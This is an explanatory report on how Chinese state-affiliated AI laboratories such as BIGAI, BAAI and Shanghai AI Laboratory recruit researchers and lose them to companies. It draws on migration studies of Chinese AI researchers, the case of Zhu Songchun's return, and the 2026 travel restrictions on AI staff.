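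Joint doctorates bring in people before companies have made them offers. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which opened in 2024, takes first-year doctoral students from leading universities. By July 2026 it had enrolled more than 800 and was working with 31 universities, according to Xinhua's *Innovation institute in Shanghai cultivates top-tier talents for artificial intelligence* (2026). Students and staff can propose projects and get three to six months to show promise, according to 世界新聞網's *AI時代來臨 最愛偏才與怪才*. They have founded 26 companies, 17 of them started by students, together worth about 4 billion yuan (more than $500 million). The institute presents these companies as a success, though such companies could make it harder for a laboratory to keep its staff.

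Shanghai AI Laboratory also tries to attract young researchers by giving them responsibility early. Its director, Zhou Bowen, told Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, that committees led by young researchers help decide research directions and who gets resources. He said that anyone with an unusual idea can ask for extra computing and staff without writing a long application, and that one doctoral student whose idea the laboratory accepted now leads a larger team than some senior researchers do. He did not say how common such cases are.

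Access to computing power also attracts researchers, particularly academics. US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and Peng Cheng Laboratory leads a state-backed effort to pool computing power for training models, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. A university professor could hardly get that much computing power alone. But the largest companies can offer it too, along with higher pay.

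### Zhu Songchun's return

Zhu Songchun is the clearest example of a senior scientist whom a state-affiliated laboratory recruited from the United States. He was a prize-winning professor of computer vision at UCLA, with a doctorate from Harvard and earlier posts at Brown and Stanford. He had also led two large American research projects that combined computer vision, cognitive science and AI.

He returned in September 2020 to found and direct BIGAI. The institute's July 2026 brochure lists the university posts and programs that came with the job. He heads Peking University's AI institute and its school of intelligence science, and has a chair at Tsinghua. In 2021 he set up special classes in general AI for students at both universities. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University opened a state key laboratory under his direction, and the education ministry backed a joint training program he had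 proposed.

China offered Zhu an institution built around his own ideas, with a supply of students and government support. He later told The Guardian that he had received resources he could never have got in the United States. His salary does not seem to be public, so it is impossible to say how much pay mattered.

His research interests also suited a state laboratory better than a company. In an interview summarized in Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that China should pursue several approaches, including models of human cognition, rather than simply copy the American focus on language models that need enormous amounts of data and computing. A researcher who wanted to train the largest possible language model would have had less reason to move.

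CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes Zhu's case as not atypical and cites Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive who joined Tsinghua in 2020. But the number of eminent returnees is little evidence of how many people had the chance to return but stayed abroad.

### Two studies of where researchers go

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

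Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups and two took senior posts at large technology companies. At most one seems to have moved mainly to a state-affiliated laboratory, though some of the professors may also have posts in one. The sample is small and covers only people who were in the United States in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start. Chinese institutions' share of the conference's top authors rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022.

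DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry in 2025. In April of that year, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that only 24% of the researchers who wrote the company's first five main papers had any American ties. Most of those who did had spent just one year in the United States.

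Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford covers 356 authors of seven papers. Of the 271 with available career records, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

This is consistent with the finding that 87% stayed in the United States. Johnston and Zegart studied people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so most of them were in China. Their 70% therefore does not measure how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to go home. The 53.5% is more informative because it shows that a Chinese company can build a frontier team largely from people trained in China. Expanding doctoral education may matter more for China than bringing top researchers back.

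### Losses to private companies

BAAI was an early leader in Chinese language models, releasing WuDao 1.0 in March 2021. Chinese commentators have compared BAAI to the Whampoa Military Academy, which trained many of the country's most famous generals. BAAI's former staff include Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best with downloadable weights.

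In *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型* (Luo, 2026), Wang Zhongyuan, president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), says the academy incubated the companies Zhipu and ModelBest. He says it finished exploring language models about two years earlier and left them to such companies. BAAI now works mainly on world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change. Wang says its job is to do important research that universities and companies are unwilling to do.

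BAAI began work on world models in 2023, the same year Yang founded Moonshot, so the dates do not show whether it chose to leave language models or had to. A laboratory that had lost its best language-model researchers would have good reason to change direction, but so would one whose job was to explore new ideas before companies could profit from them.

Researchers leaving Western frontier laboratories have also preferred companies. Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind to Alibaba, and Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind to ByteDance, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. These are only the moves that made news, but a state frontier laboratory would most need researchers like these.

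City governments now compete for founders as well as laboratory staff. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and set up a company in Shanghai, reportedly valued at $2 billion. City News Service's *A Shanghai Coup* reports that Shanghai Engine Fund, which supports early-stage technology companies, was among the investors, and that the city also offers computing subsidies.

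### Travel restrictions

China also tries to keep AI researchers by restricting their travel abroad. It has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval for trips abroad. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

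By September, some spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Separate rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The reports on AI staff rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

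Travel limits probably make it harder for a Chinese researcher to take a job in California, but they also give a researcher already there a strong reason not to go home, especially one with family in both countries. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before officials consider them important. Sheehan and Zhuang collected their data before the 2026 restrictions, so it cannot show whether returns to China have slowed since.

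### Who builds China's leading models

China's top AI talent emerged mostly at large technology companies and start-ups, according to Bloomberg. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are much better known for their models in 2026 than any state-affiliated laboratory is. All the keynote speakers at a January summit on frontier AI in Beijing came from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), though this is weak evidence by itself because Zhipu co-hosted the event.

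The laboratories have largely stopped competing with them directly. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that the top state-funded institutes were exploring alternatives to large language models. Zhou said in July 2026 that Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has released its own language models, would concentrate on AI for scientific research instead of the crowded field of coding (Huang, 2026, *WAIC大咖说*).

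There is a good case for this division of labor. At the January summit, Yao Shunyu said that Chinese researchers quickly master a method once someone has proved it works, but that too few take risks on unproven ones. A laboratory with stable funding can tolerate more failures than a start-up.

China's experience suggests that freedom from civil-service rules is not enough for a state laboratory to recruit and keep frontier researchers. Chinese state-affiliated laboratories can legally pay market wages and offer computing, students and prestigious joint posts. Yet people who want to build the best language model still mostly do it in companies, where they can own shares and decide what to build. This doesn't show that states cannot recruit such researchers, because the laboratories may not have been trying to keep the people who now run Moonshot and Zhipu. An American state laboratory would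 face stronger competition, because American companies have more computing and their shares have made many employees rich.

A laboratory that trains people and then loses them to domestic start-ups has still succeeded if the government wants the country to have strong AI companies. But if the government wants to control the most capable model itself, these departures would leave it dependent on companies its former staff had founded.
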